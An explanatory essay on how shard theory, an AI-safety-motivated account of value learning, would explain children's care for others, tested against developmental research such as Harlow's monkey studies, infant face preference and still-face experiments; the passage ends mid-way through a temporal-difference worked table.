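# How Shard Theory Explains Children's Care for Others

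## The learning theory behind the story

Shard theory is an account of how people acquire their values. Quintin Pope, then a PhD student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, worked most of it out in 2022, in essays that Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) collected as a sequence titled *Shard Theory*. The main essay, "The shard theory of human values", came out that September. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), defines a value as an influence on a person's decisions that past rewards have built up and that becomes active in certain contexts. Pope and Turner work on AI safety, and they studied people because they hoped to copy the process. If simple signals can turn babies into adults with broadly decent values, something similar might work in a machine.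 Because the theory makes claims about human brains, it can also be assessed as a theory of child development.

Shard theory tries to explain, among other things, why people care about each other. A child's genes contain no description of her mother or of the friend she will make at nursery, yet most children come to care about such people. Care here means concern for another's wellbeing that guides a child's choices even when she expects no reaction, approval or other return. This is narrower than prosocial behaviour, the psychologists' term for helping, sharing or comforting, whatever the motive. In 2022, Turner asked why nearly everyone ends up caring about some other people if genes cannot build a circuit that rewards thoughts about them.

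### What the theory assumes about the brain

One of Pope and Turner's three assumptions is that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of the perceiving, thinking and deciding, starts out locally random. Genes determine its large-scale layout, but its fine wiring is random at first, and experience then shapes it. On this view, a newborn has no neurons set aside for the idea of a dog or a grandmother.

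Shard theory also assumes that the brain does self-supervised learning, which means it learns by predicting its own next experience and correcting the error, without needing a reward. Over months and years, this builds a world model, the brain's learned representation of how things are and what will happen next.

The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning, driven by a crude inborn reward system. The system's circuits respond to simple things, such as sugar on the tongue, by producing a signal that strengthens whatever thinking and action led to it. Pope and Turner call this signal reward, but they don't mean something a person works for, as in everyday English. A second process, credit assignment, determines which of the preceding thoughts and actions the reward strengthens.

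Pope has since hedged most of this. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that genes give the cortex structure at birth but not much information about how to behave. Some regions have more built in than others, he said, and the prefrontal cortex is among those with the least. He added learned reinforcers to the reward system. These are things that become rewarding because they reliably come before a reward, as when a sound becomes rewarding to a dog that always hears it before a treat. He also thought infants probably have an inborn tendency to look at faces more than at other things. That tendency changes what a baby learns about, although it is neither a reward nor a prediction, and a theory of how children come to care for people presumably needs it.

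When Filan asked why anyone should believe this account, Pope pointed to a series of fifteen essays by Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, and to resemblances between brains and artificial neural networks. When people and a language model process the same text, a simple linear formula can predict much of the people's recorded brain activity from the model's internal activity. The predictions are far better with a trained model than with an untrained one. This is decent evidence that two very different learners come to represent language in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence about the state of an infant's cortex at birth or which inborn rewards act on it, and the account of how children come to care for others depends on both.

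### What genes cannot reach

Turner concluded from the random start of the cortex that genes cannot directly locate concepts the brain learns after birth, and so cannot attach rewards to them. He called this information inaccessibility.

Turner came to this view through a problem in AI. Suppose that engineers want a system that values trees. The system will learn a concept of a tree somewhere in its network, but nobody can predict where or how it will be encoded. So nobody can write a program before training that reads how many trees the system believes there are and rewards it accordingly. Turner thinks that the same limit applies to the genome and the human brain. His standard example is death, a concept that "probably will not form at a predictable neural address", so genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. He says that genes also cannot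 detect when someone is thinking about their family or judging that another person has higher status. He admits that he once pictured care as the work of an inborn circuit that detected when he was thinking of helping a friend and produced reward.

The claim is narrower than it may sound. Genes still shape the whole adult brain indirectly, by setting up the learning. They can also reach the senses directly, because the nerves from the eye and the tongue run to places that are the same in everyone. Turner has no quarrel with an inborn circuit that takes its input from the retina and responds to cute faces. (The smile detector, a hypothetical inborn circuit that gives reward when the baby sees a smile, gets into the theory by this route.)

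Turner uses the example of people blind from birth to answer the objection that learned concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. If edge detectors form in one place and shape detectors next to them, the concept of a person might reliably form a little further along, where a circuit could detect it. But the brains of people blind from birth are organized quite differently, so a circuit tied to the usual location would miss the concept, and they should then care less about others. Pope told Filan that blind and sighted people hardly differ in their moral values, even though evolution can have done little to tune the learning process for blindness.

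This seems a good argument against a detector that looks in a fixed place. It does not rule out every way genes might access a learned concept, and Turner never said it did. In 2022 he put the chance that evolution had found a workaround at under 4%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024, after researchers found a way to confine what an artificial network learns to chosen regions of the network. Pope also accepts that genes can set up learning so that the brain forms pointers from an inborn signal to whatever in the world model predicts that signal. The theory's main rival builds on possibilities of this sort.

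Another argument is that the genome is too small to specify most of an adult's desires one by one. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory from behaviour genetics, notes that people have around 25,000 genes and some 100 trillion synapses. The commenter guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions. But the genome could still encode a few intricate circuits, and one of them could be for caring about other people.

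### A baby and a juice pouch

If inborn rewards are few and crude, some process has to turn them into values. Pope and Turner trace this process in detail for only one value, a baby's liking for juice. They offer their account of the mechanism as speculation, without experimental evidence.

Suppose that genes build a circuit that gives reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. At first she moves more or less at random. Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) tells the same story with a lollipop, and there too the baby finds the sugar by accident. Eventually a pouch of juice gets to her mouth, the circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that had just been running. After enough repetitions she has a reflex, but only a reflex, to reach for a pouch in the middle of her view. A pouch behind her back doesn't affect what she does, because nothing in her brain yet represents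 things she cannot see.

Meanwhile, self-supervised learning has been building a rough world model, which doesn't depend on the sugar reward. Now she can represent a pouch that is out of sight. One day, while her world model represents the juice as behind her, she happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, grabs it by the old reflex, drinks, and gets the reward. This time credit assignment strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and it ties the turn to the state of her world model when she turned, roughly "the juice is behind me". A learned concept can now trigger an action, without her genes having had to locate that concept in her brain.

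The baby has learned to predict her own experience, so she already knows what tends to follow from her movements. Simple planning needs little beyond these predictions. She can use a rule such as "if this movement will bring a pouch into view, make it," and the rule grows stronger when it leads to sugar. Such rules also chain together. In the lollipop version, crying happens to bring the sweet within range of the reaching reflex, so the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching.

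By now other rewards have built other habits and preferences, and these conflict with one another. A baby who turns to the juice, then to a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets neither. Pope and Turner say such conflicts are settled by a kind of bidding. When the juice-related computations are active, they make the baby more likely to carry out plans that, according to her world model, end with her drinking juice, and they may make other plans less likely. "Bid" is only a metaphor for this influence on the decision. At this stage, Pope and Turner call the juice-related computations a juice-shard.

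The inborn circuit does not change between the first accidental sip and the planned trip across the room. It still responds to sugar when the baby is hungry. But the baby has different thoughts when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens different thoughts. Care for others may grow in the same way, as a crude signal strengthens a child's increasingly rich thoughts about other people.

### Why the shard aims at juice and not at reward

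Pope and Turner deny that the baby ends up wanting the reward itself, with juice as a means to it. This is important for explaining care because if children learned to pursue only their own reward signal, a kind act would be a way of setting off a pleasant circuit.

In shard theory, credit assignment strengthens only the computations that took part in a decision. The baby's decision involved the sight of the pouch, perhaps the belief that it was behind her, and the movements of turning and grabbing. She has no concept of a sugar circuit, so the thought "this will set off my sugar circuit" played no part in the decision and could not be strengthened. On AXRP, Pope compares reward to a chisel that shapes values and is not itself the thing valued. Turner gives the example of a machine trained with rewards to put away trash in a room with blue walls. The walls are blue every time the reward comes,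 but nobody expects the machine to start valuing blue walls, and he sees no reason to think it is more likely to value reward.

People come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, if they ever do, and this timing helps Udell's argument. By the time they learn of it, their values can weigh against stimulating it directly. An adult who likes juice might learn that an electrode could stimulate her sugar circuit. She can foresee that she would probably drink less juice with the electrode in, so her juice-shard pushes against the operation. Udell gives the same explanation for why most people stay off heroin even though they know how strongly it would act on their reward circuits.

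Turner's essay on the subject concentrates on learning methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly after each reward, without planning over a model of the world, although he expected the conclusion to hold more widely. The baby in the juice story, however, does plan over a model of the world. The essayist Gwern has argued against Turner that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward, and nobody can say with much confidence whether the brain does. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* takes up this dispute. In a 2026 talk, the researcher de Font Reaulx described the underlying tension between two requirements for whatever plays the part of reward in people. It should be simple enough to match inborn signals, and it should also be what a person basically tries to achieve. Shard theory drops the second requirement, because it holds that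 reward only updates the shards and that the shards determine what a person values.

Even if the whole argument is right, it also leaves a gap, because it shows why the baby need not aim at reward but not that she aims at juice. Her expectation of a sweet taste very likely influenced the decision too, as did the look of the pouch, and credit assignment as described would strengthen both. Udell accepts something close to this, and expects anything the baby can represent that helps bring in more reward to gain at least some lasting influence on her decisions. Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Whether someone wants the thing itself or the pleasure it gives hardly matters with juice, but it matters a great deal when the thing is another person's happiness.

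### Shards, subshards and values

A shard is a set of learned influences on decisions that grew from similar past rewards and is most active in situations like the ones that produced those rewards. The juice-shard includes all the grabbing, turning and planning that sugar from juice has built up in the baby. A subshard is one component of a shard with its own trigger, such as the rule to grab a pouch in plain view. The definition of a shard here groups influences by their shared history. Udell defines the terms slightly differently, by what the circuits do: any learned computation that steers behaviour in some context is a shard, the simplest shards are subshards, and typical shards are chains of subshards.

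The situation that activates a shard includes the person's state of mind as well as what is in front of her. Pope gives the example of someone who hides biscuits from herself. The shards that are active while she thinks about her health lead her to put the packet out of sight, because seeing it would activate other shards.

When Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding, they do not mean that shards are little people with plans of their own. A rule that moves an arm towards a pouch has no beliefs or foresight, and the shard that contains it uses the same world model and planning as every other shard in the brain. Udell goes further and treats an adult's large shards as negotiators clever enough to scheme against each other, but the juice story does not require this. When Filan asked Pope whether the same shard both suggests plans and judges them, Pope said that he had no evidence for preferring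 one picture over another.

In shard theory, a "value" is any influence on decisions that is active in some contexts, so a baby's pull towards juice is a value in the same sense as an adult's devotion to her children. "Desire" or "preference" would be closer to ordinary English. Pope accepts that people usually reserve "value" for something narrower, and he suggests that they mostly apply it to influences that they endorse on reflection and that others encourage in them. For example, most people would want to stay good in the future, but few would mind a pill that made them better at one programming language than another. It is therefore much easier to show that a child has a value in shard theory's broad sense than to show that she cares about others.

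### The algorithm that nobody has specified

All of this depends on credit assignment, but Pope and Turner do not specify the algorithm the brain uses for it. They suppose that the basic procedure is crude and that people somehow build up to a better one.

Udell guesses that a primitive version might take the computations that ran during the last thirty seconds, subtract those that were already running just before, and strengthen the rest. A brain could plausibly do this, but the method is imprecise. If a baby kicked her leg on the way to the lollipop, the kick would be strengthened too. Udell expects such accidental effects to fade, because kicking does not reliably lead to sugar and will as often precede something unpleasant, while reaching keeps leading to sugar. But the effect would not fade for anything that reliably accompanies the reward, and when a baby comforts someone and gets a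 smile, the smile and the other person's relief will usually arrive together.

Udell also admits that shard theory has no good account of why people get better at credit assignment as they grow older. Older people are better than babies at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without a new penalty to prompt them. If credit assignment is done by inborn circuits that have no access to the world model, growing wiser should not improve it. Perhaps people learn to choose which memories and thoughts they dwell on, and so do some of the strengthening and weakening themselves, but Udell calls this underexplained.

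## The story step by step, and what its authors wrote

Pope and Turner never wrote a full account of how a baby's first rewards lead to an adult's care for other people. Parts of it appear in several essays in *Shard Theory*, some by Turner alone and some by both, and in replies to readers. Turner did once give the form that a full account would take, in the discussion of his and Pope's 2022 essay "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment". A reader there doubted that anyone had ever explained anything in human psychology mechanistically, play by play, and asked for an example.

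Turner answered with two explanations of why humans are nice. The first, that evolution selected them to be nice, gives no mechanism. The second outlines one, with letters as placeholders for the details. In this outline, reward circuits A, B and C built up the habits of thought that make people nice, which tends to happen in childhood because of experiences D, E and F. Credit assignment worked properly because the child had already learned most of the relevant concepts through prediction, as developmental timelines G, H and I show. Turner also left room for "natural abstractions", the idea that different learners in the same world end up with much the same concepts. He added, "I can only fill in parts of this story for now".

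In Turner's outline, the concepts come before the rewards. If a child were rewarded for comforting someone before she had any idea of another person's distress, credit assignment could strengthen little more than her movements. The outline uses letters to stand for the circuits, the experiences and the timelines, but it leaves out whatever turns a habit of acting nicely into concern for the other person.

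People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what their designers intend, had a practical reason to want such a story, and Filan made it the first topic of his interview with Pope on AXRP. Humans are the only known general intelligence that comes to have values compatible with human ones. Some process in childhood must therefore produce those values, and Turner and Pope thought this question was worth working on because it was guaranteed to have an answer. Critics replied that people treat each other decently partly because they have roughly equal power, and that others had already studied the human mechanisms and concluded that these would not carry over to AI. A defender of the essay answered that nobody understands the mechanisms well enough to say so, and added that no bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics of birds also works for much larger machines.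 The defender also pointed out that choosing the most caring person out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, or ten halvings of the group. If so little selection makes a large difference, more selection could probably increase care further.

Put together, what Pope and Turner wrote suggests a story in five steps:

1. Inborn circuits give the child reward for contact, smiles and approval.
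2. The child learns to represent other people's states.
3. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that used those representations when a reward came.
4. These computations grow into shards that favour other people's wellbeing.
5. The shards spread to more people and survive when the child is old enough to reflect on them.

To see how the steps would fit together, imagine a toddler called Nora who lives with her father.

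### Step 1: the first social rewards

When Nora was a newborn, her father's touch set off an inborn circuit whenever he held her. Some weeks later, his smile began to do the same. Now that she is nearly two, he also praises her, and she finds the praise rewarding.

Pope and Turner use the smile as their example, but they qualify it with "perhaps". CHAI's summary omits that word and states as fact that a person's reward centre activates when they see a friend smile, which makes the theory sound more settled than Pope and Turner claimed. Touch could easily be added to the story, because Turner allows for inborn circuits that take their input from the senses.

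Approval is harder to fit into the theory because it is a judgement in someone else's head, which by Turner's argument the child's genes cannot detect. Praise would have to reach Nora's reward system through something her senses can detect, such as a warm tone of voice, or she would have to learn that praise is worth having. In the discussion of the main essay, a reply defending the theory suggested only that feedback from other people "probably" turns into reward events in the brain, which leave a person slightly more prosocial.

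Nobody has settled how many such circuits there are. In one reader's interpretation of the theory, people have a general learning algorithm, plus a number of slightly makeshift nudges from evolution towards things like friendship and eating when hungry, some of which they share with other social primates. One of the authors replied that this was correct. So the theory allows for more social rewards than the smile, but nobody can test this step without a list of them.

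### Step 2: what Nora knows about her father

Nora spends much of her day with her father, so she gets a lot of practice predicting him. If he groans and holds his knee, he will be slow to get up and play. If he is cheerful, he will probably agree to another story. Her predictions improve once her world model keeps track of something like "Dad is hurt" or "Dad is happy". Self-supervised learning could build these representations.

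Pope and Turner make the general argument that prediction builds a world model. It is natural to extend this to other people's feelings, but doing so requires evidence about what toddlers can represent and when. This is where Turner's G, H and I would go.

Practically everyone may have to learn this. Kaj Sotala argues in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) that people simulate what others want in almost every social situation, because they could hardly coordinate otherwise. When two people carry a table across a room, each takes the end that saves them both walking, and they don't need to speak. But another of his examples suggests that the skill doesn't make anyone kind. A servant who hates his despotic master still has to predict the master's wishes to avoid punishment. Nora could likewise become very good at reading her father's moods and use this only to choose when to ask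 for a biscuit.

### Step 3: the smile and the blanket

One afternoon Nora's father bangs his knee on a table. Nora walks over with the blanket she carries everywhere and pushes it at him. He stops groaning, smiles and picks her up, and she gets reward from the smile and the contact. Credit assignment strengthens her tendency to walk over and hold out the blanket, and ties it to the state of her world model at the time, roughly "Dad is hurt". The next time she hears him groan, even from another room, she is a little more likely to bring him something.

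This follows the pattern of the juice story, but Pope and Turner never apply that pattern to a toddler and a hurt parent. Their closest passage, about the smile detector, concerns an adult making a child happy. The adult does something for the child, who smiles. If the adult has the hypothetical circuit, the smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the action. Those thoughts then become more likely when there is a child nearby to make happy.

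This passage is limited as an account of how care begins. An adult who sets out to please a child probably already wants to do so and has a detailed idea of what children enjoy, so the smile may only strengthen an existing concern. Nora has no such history, and in her case the smile comes from the adult. To apply the passage to her, one has to assume that the circuit works in early childhood and responds to an adult's face, and that her representation of her father's pain played some part in what she did. If she brought him the blanket because she wanted to be picked up, the reward would strengthen different thoughts.

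This step has a worked example in the juice story and a tentative parallel in the smile passage, but Pope and Turner left others to work out the case that matters most for children's care.

### Step 4: from a habit to a shard

Over the next year, when her father is unhappy, Nora often brings him a plaster or a favourite toy, or pats his back, and he usually smiles or hugs her. In shard theory, the strengthened computations would join into a shard, as the computations for grabbing and turning did for juice. When her father is unhappy, this shard makes her more likely to carry out plans that, according to her world model, end with him feeling better.

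The published example of a social shard is weaker than this. In CHAI's summary, a friend's smile strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. This forms a "friendship-shard" that influences the person to spend time with the friend again when the friend is nearby. Someone with that shard could still take little interest in the friend during a long illness, when their time together was no fun. In the main essay, Pope and Turner also warn that reinforcement between real friends probably works differently from their simple example. One has to add a shard that favours the other person's wellbeing, and not just their company.

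Sotala takes a different approach but reaches the same difficulty. In his account, people care about someone when they simulate what that person wants and an extra component makes them value that person getting it. His example is a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. The dolls don't particularly interest him, but he is happy to hear that she has a new one because he can predict how much she will enjoy it. One commenter objected that the extra component was the hard part, and asked what it was and how it worked. Sotala said he did not know. He tentatively guessed that infants might find it rewarding to come up with actions that an adult seems to approve of.

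That guess is close to shard theory, in which reward would supply the extra component. But the servant also wants the despot's approval. A child who had learned only to find actions that adults approve of could seem caring as long as an adult was watching.

### Step 5: more people, and second thoughts

At nursery Nora meets a boy called Sam. When he cries, her world model represents his distress much as it represents her father's, so the shard becomes active and she offers him the blanket. Sam cheers up, or a teacher praises her, and the reward strengthens the shard in this new setting. By the time she is an adult, she cares about her friends and colleagues and perhaps about strangers. She can also reflect on this, and she wants to go on caring.

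Pope and Turner say more about what limits the spread of a shard than about what drives it. They say shards depend on the situation, which helps them explain why people would save a child drowning in front of them but do much less for a child far away. The theory can account for either a wide or a narrow circle of concern by how varied the child's experiences were, so it is hard to test unless someone says in advance which situations will count as similar. In the discussion of the 2022 essay, several people mentioned vegans, pet owners and loving parents to show that care can extend to beings with much less power. One vegan, who saw animals as equal to children in moral importance, suspected that a parental instinct was at work. The theory needs to explain these cases, and the discussion gave no mechanism for them.

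A better argument that care would survive reflection resembles the argument about the electrode. A person who considers changing her values has to judge the change by the values she already has. Someone defending the 2022 essay said they did not want to acquire the goal of murdering their friends, or to remove the desire not to, because they valued their friends and wanted them to go on existing.

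This was a reply to a critic who had said that people do tamper with such feelings, for instance by taking MDMA to feel more love or by giving soldiers drugs that make them ruthless. The defender answered that people do this to serve their other goals. That seems right, but it means care survives only if it is strong enough. An adult Nora who badly wanted to succeed in a ruthless business might decide to care less. By the same argument, people would also keep whatever the earlier steps had produced. If Nora had grown up wanting only to be liked, she could reflect on that and decide to keep it too.

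### What Pope and Turner left out

In the main essay, Pope and Turner acknowledge several gaps in their explanation, including that they do not understand social penalties such as embarrassment. Nora's father also frowns, for instance when she snatches a toy from another child. His frown might work through an inborn circuit, as his smile does, but with the opposite effect. Embarrassment is harder to explain because it seems to require some idea of how one looks to other people, which is the sort of learned concept that Turner thinks genes cannot locate. Sotala suggests that after a person is shamed, part of their mind may keep simulating whoever shamed them, as an inner critic. If this happens in children, a child who behaves well when alone might still be avoiding shame.

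Pope and Turner also leave out learned reinforcers, imitation, culture and moral reasoning. Learned reinforcers, which Pope added later, could change Nora's story considerably. Signs that her father feels better tend to come just before he smiles at her, so those signs might become rewarding themselves. She would then have a reason to comfort him even when he was too tired to smile, though the reward would still depend on her seeing some improvement.

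Imitation might explain why Nora brings the blanket, even if she was never rewarded for comforting. If her father has always brought it to her when she was hurt, she may simply be copying him. Infants copy their caregivers in other ways too. In Sotala's example, an infant who is unsure whether something is dangerous looks at how the caregiver reacts and then reacts the same way. Imitation would help shard theory with one problem, because the first act of comfort would no longer have to be an accident. But it would also make the smile less important, since a child who copies a kind parent might keep doing so for reasons that have little to do with the smiles she gets.

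Culture and moral reasoning probably matter most when a child comes to care about more people. A teacher's rule that everybody gets a turn could lead Nora to consider children she doesn't like. Years later, an argument that distant strangers matter as much as neighbours could lead her to give money to people she will never meet. Without these influences, the story would do little to explain why two children with equally affectionate parents might grow up to disagree about who deserves their concern.

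## The first rewards: contact, smiles and approval

Nora's story so far only assumes that a hug, a smile and a word of praise work as rewards. Turner argues that inborn circuits can detect only things that reach every baby's senses in much the same form, such as pressure on the skin or a simple pattern of light and dark. Even when a circuit could detect such a thing, researchers still have to show that the thing works as a reward. A reward strengthens whatever led to it, so the best test is to let a baby's action bring about a hug or a smile and see whether she repeats the action. Most research on babies measures something easier, such as how long they look at a thing or how upset they get when it stops.

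### Contact

In the 1950s, most psychologists thought that babies came to love their mothers because their mothers fed them. On this theory, relief from hunger, thirst and pain is rewarding from birth, and the mother becomes rewarding because she is reliably present when that relief comes. Simply Psychology's *Harry Harlow Monkey Experiments in Psychology* calls this the "cupboard love" theory.

The psychologist Harry Harlow tested the theory on rhesus monkeys. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes how he gave eight newborns two artificial mothers each, one made of bare wire mesh and the other of wood covered with sponge rubber and terry cloth. Both gave off heat. For four of the monkeys only the wire mother gave milk, and for the other four only the cloth mother did. An automatic recorder logged how long each monkey spent on each mother over 165 days.

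Both groups spent most of their time on the cloth mother, often 17 to 18 hours a day according to Simply Psychology's *Harlow Monkey Experiment*, and little more than an hour on the wire one. In a 1960 film used as teaching material in Comer's *"Wire Mothers" and Attachment*, Harlow gives similar figures for a monkey that got all its milk from the wire mother. It climbs onto the wire mother to drink and then goes back to the cloth one. As monkeys like this one got older, they responded less to the wire mother and more to the cloth mother. If milk made a mother valuable, they should have grown more attached to the wire mother as they learned where the milk came from.

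Four other monkeys provide even clearer evidence against the feeding theory. They grew up without a cloth or wire mother and were already eating solid food when they got one of each at 250 days old. For a day or two they screamed and kept as far away as they could. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and under an hour and a half on the wire one, although neither had ever fed them. Nine hours is only about half the time the other monkeys spent on their cloth mothers, which suggests that early contact matters too, though Harlow pointed out that these monkeys were also older.

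The detector for this reward could be simple. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) found that heating the cloth mother did not make her more attractive to baby monkeys, and that they left a heating pad for an unheated cloth mother, although he kept the laboratory warm and thought a cold room might give a different result. The monkeys did prefer a mother that rocked to one that stood still. So the circuit seems to need a soft surface, perhaps something to cling to, and some motion, which the skin, muscles and inner ear can detect without learning. Human skin also contains slow nerve fibres, called C-tactile afferents, that respond most strongly to gentle stroking at roughly one to ten centimetres a second, about as fast as a parent strokes a baby. Human genes could use this signal to detect affectionate touch, but the fibres' response does not prove that babies find the touch rewarding.

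Hours of clinging don't prove reward, as another of Harlow's comparisons shows. Monkeys that had both a cloth mother and a padded crib spent more time on the crib, probably because the mother's steep sides made it hard to sleep on. Yet in a strange room they clearly preferred the mother.

The monkeys' efforts to reach the cloth mother are better evidence. When Harlow frightened them with a mechanical bear that marched forward beating a drum, they ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them, and they did so more consistently with experience. He also put the cloth mother behind a door that opened only when a monkey undid a three-part mechanical puzzle. After he had separated the monkeys from their mothers, they worked at the puzzle far more when the cloth mother was inside than when the compartment was empty. This comes close to the ideal test, because the monkeys worked for contact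 and got it.

Harlow thought that monkey and human babies did not differ fundamentally in affectionate behaviour such as clinging and nursing. Nobody can test this by raising children with wire mothers, and many people think he should not have raised monkeys that way. Radetzki (2018), in *Harlow's Famous Monkey Study*, collects criticism of the work as cruel and even sadistic. The nearest human evidence comes from children who spent their early years in bleak institutions, but they lacked much else as well as touch. Still, contact is the strongest of Nora's three rewards, because an inborn circuit could easily detect it and monkeys, our close relatives, will work to get it.

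### Faces, and looking at them

Human newborns look longer at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth than at the same blobs upside down. According to *Face detection mechanisms*, a 2024 review, they do this within minutes of birth and perhaps even in the womb. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) note the common objection that most newborns in these experiments have already had several hours to look at people. They therefore also tested newly hatched chicks, which can take the test before seeing any face. Chicks and tortoises with no experience of faces show the preference too. The review concludes that the mechanism is inborn and probably lies below the cortex. This is compatible with shard theory, whose claim about random wiring concerns the cortex.

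Researchers disagree about what the mechanism detects, and it may not be faces. *Face Processing in Early Development* reports that newborns in one experiment preferred any pattern with more elements in its upper half, whether or not it looked like a face, perhaps because the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field is more sensitive. Experimenters no longer find a preference for the upright pattern when they swap dark and light. The mechanism may need dark eyes on a paler background, or, as *Face perception and processing in early infancy* suggests, the swap may just make the pattern harder for a newborn to pick out. The disagreement hardly matters for the explanation of care, because newborns are close to faces for much of the time they are awake, so even a crude bias towards top-heavy patterns would lead them to look at people often enough.

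Whether looking at a face is rewarding matters much more. A baby's eyes might turn to a face by reflex, as a hand jerks back from something hot, and a reflex needs no reward. Pope does not count the bias toward faces as a reward.

The preference for faces also changes with age in a way that makes it hard to interpret as a reward. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* compares studies that used still images. Newborns preferred faces, but most studies of babies between one and three months old found no preference, and it became consistent only after three and a half months. Some of this gap may be noise, because young babies are fidgety and hard to test, and one study found a preference at two months when it showed the images for longer. But if the sight of a face were a steady inborn reward, and looking time measured it, we would not expect such a gap.

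In *Infants prefer the faces of strangers or mothers to morphed faces*, babies between seven and twelve months old saw pictures of their mother, a stranger and a blend of the two. They looked at the blend least, although this was clear only from nine months. They looked at their mother and the stranger for about the same amount of time. This probably doesn't mean that a stranger is as rewarding as their mother, because babies look at what is new to them as well as what they like.

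Turner's example of a circuit for cute faces has slightly more evidence. *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* showed children aged three to six human and animal faces that had been altered to look more or less like a baby's. For both kinds of face, the children looked longer at the more babyish versions and rated them as cuter. A cuteness rating is probably closer to a measure of reward than looking time is. But even the youngest children could already have learned what is cute, and the experiment didn't test whether they would do anything to see the faces.

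### Smiles

Recognizing a smile, as in Pope and Turner's example, requires a finer detector than recognizing a face. Three blobs are enough to trigger a newborn's preference, but they lack the curve of the mouth and the tightening around the eyes that distinguish a smile from a blank expression. So the research on newborns does not directly support a smile detector. At best, it suggests where an inborn circuit might get some of its input.

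Babies usually begin to smile at people at about six to eight weeks old. This is evidence that people have begun to please them, or at least that people trigger their smiles, but we can't tell from it which part of the encounter they like. By then a baby has also seen hundreds of smiles from people about to feed, stroke or pick her up, so she could have learned even a clear liking for smiles.

The best-known experiment on the subject is the still-face procedure, which Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced in 1978. A parent plays with a baby face to face, then stops and looks at her with a neutral expression for two or three minutes without smiling, speaking or touching her, and then starts playing again. *The Many Faces of the Still-Face Paradigm* (Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg, 2009) reviews over 80 studies that used the procedure. During the still face, babies smiled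 less, looked at the parent less and showed more distress. Some of the bad mood lasted after the parent started playing again.

These are averages, and individual babies vary a great deal. Mesman, Linting and colleagues (2013) tested 115 babies at three and six months. Only a minority showed the expected changes in distress and gaze, and a baby's reaction at three months did not predict her reaction at six months. *The effect of still-face paradigm on infant behavior* similarly reports that, among 123 Dutch and 63 Chinese four-month-olds, smiling and gaze fell on average in both countries, but only a minority of babies showed the full pattern. If every baby has the same inborn smile circuit, other things must strongly affect how she behaves when the smiles stop.

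The still-face experiment is good evidence that babies care whether a parent responds to them. It is weaker evidence for the smile detector, because the parent withholds smiles, speech and touch all at once, and the baby may be reacting to the loss of the voice or touch. The experiment also doesn't test whether a smile would make the baby more likely to repeat something she had done.

Rheingold, Gewirtz and Ross came closer to such a test in *Social Conditioning of Vocalizations in the Infant* (1959). An adult leaned over three-month-olds, at first without expression. Then, each time a baby made a sound, the adult smiled, clucked and lightly touched the baby's belly. The babies made more sounds, and fewer again when the adult stopped responding, as expected if the attention was a reward. But friendly attention might make babies noisier even when it doesn't follow a sound, which would involve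 no learning. Later experiments that checked for this gave conflicting results. Here too, the smile came with a sound and a touch.

The evidence for voices is cleaner. DeCasper and Fifer, in *Of Human Bonding* (1980), let newborns under three days old control a recording by changing the rhythm of their sucking. One rhythm turned on the mother's voice and another a stranger's, and most of the babies shifted towards the rhythm that produced their mother's voice. So a voice can reward an action within days of birth. This reward already depended on experience, since the babies preferred their mother's voice, which they had heard in the womb.

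### Why approval is harder to detect

Suppose Nora, now a little older, carries a plate to the table and her brother says "Well done". The next day she drops the plate, and he says the same words with the same grin. To tell praise from mockery, she has to know what just happened, what her brother wanted to happen and how he usually talks to her. She has to learn all of this. A circuit that responds to a smiling mouth and a cheerful voice would reward her for dropping the plate. It would also fail to respond when her father watches approvingly from across the room and says nothing.

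Pope gave a partial answer elsewhere on AXRP, when Filan asked him how genes could influence something as abstract as religiousness. He replied that genes do not need an exact detector for a complicated thing, only something in the senses that tends to go with it. For approval, that could be a warm tone of voice. Adults often use this tone with babies and rarely mean it sarcastically, so the crude detector would usually be right. It would become less accurate as the child grew up and met teasing, flattery and irony, which is also when approval becomes more important to her.

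So an inborn circuit could probably make a child's first experiences of approval rewarding, but it probably couldn't track approval after that. The rest could be explained by a more specialized inborn signal, as in Steven Byrnes's rival account, or by learning.

### How a voice gains value

When Pope added learned reinforcers to shard theory on AXRP, he described them as a "learned value function". This is a technical use of "value". It means an estimate of how much reward is on the way, and has nothing to do with values in shard theory's sense. The standard method of learning such an estimate is the temporal-difference rule, which compares what the brain expected with what it finds a moment later:

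δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, and r is the reward that arrives between them. V(s) is the reward the brain expects from s onwards. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for slightly less. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The brain adds a fraction of δ to V(s). In many learning algorithms, the same error also makes the learner more or less likely to repeat what it has just done.

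Nora is a few weeks old. Her father speaks as he comes to her cot, and then he picks her up. We can assume that the contact gives a reward of 1, that no further reward follows, and that her brain corrects half of each prediction error. His voice starts with a value of 0.

| Time he picks her up | Value of his voice before | Error δ | Value of his voice after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
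| Second | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

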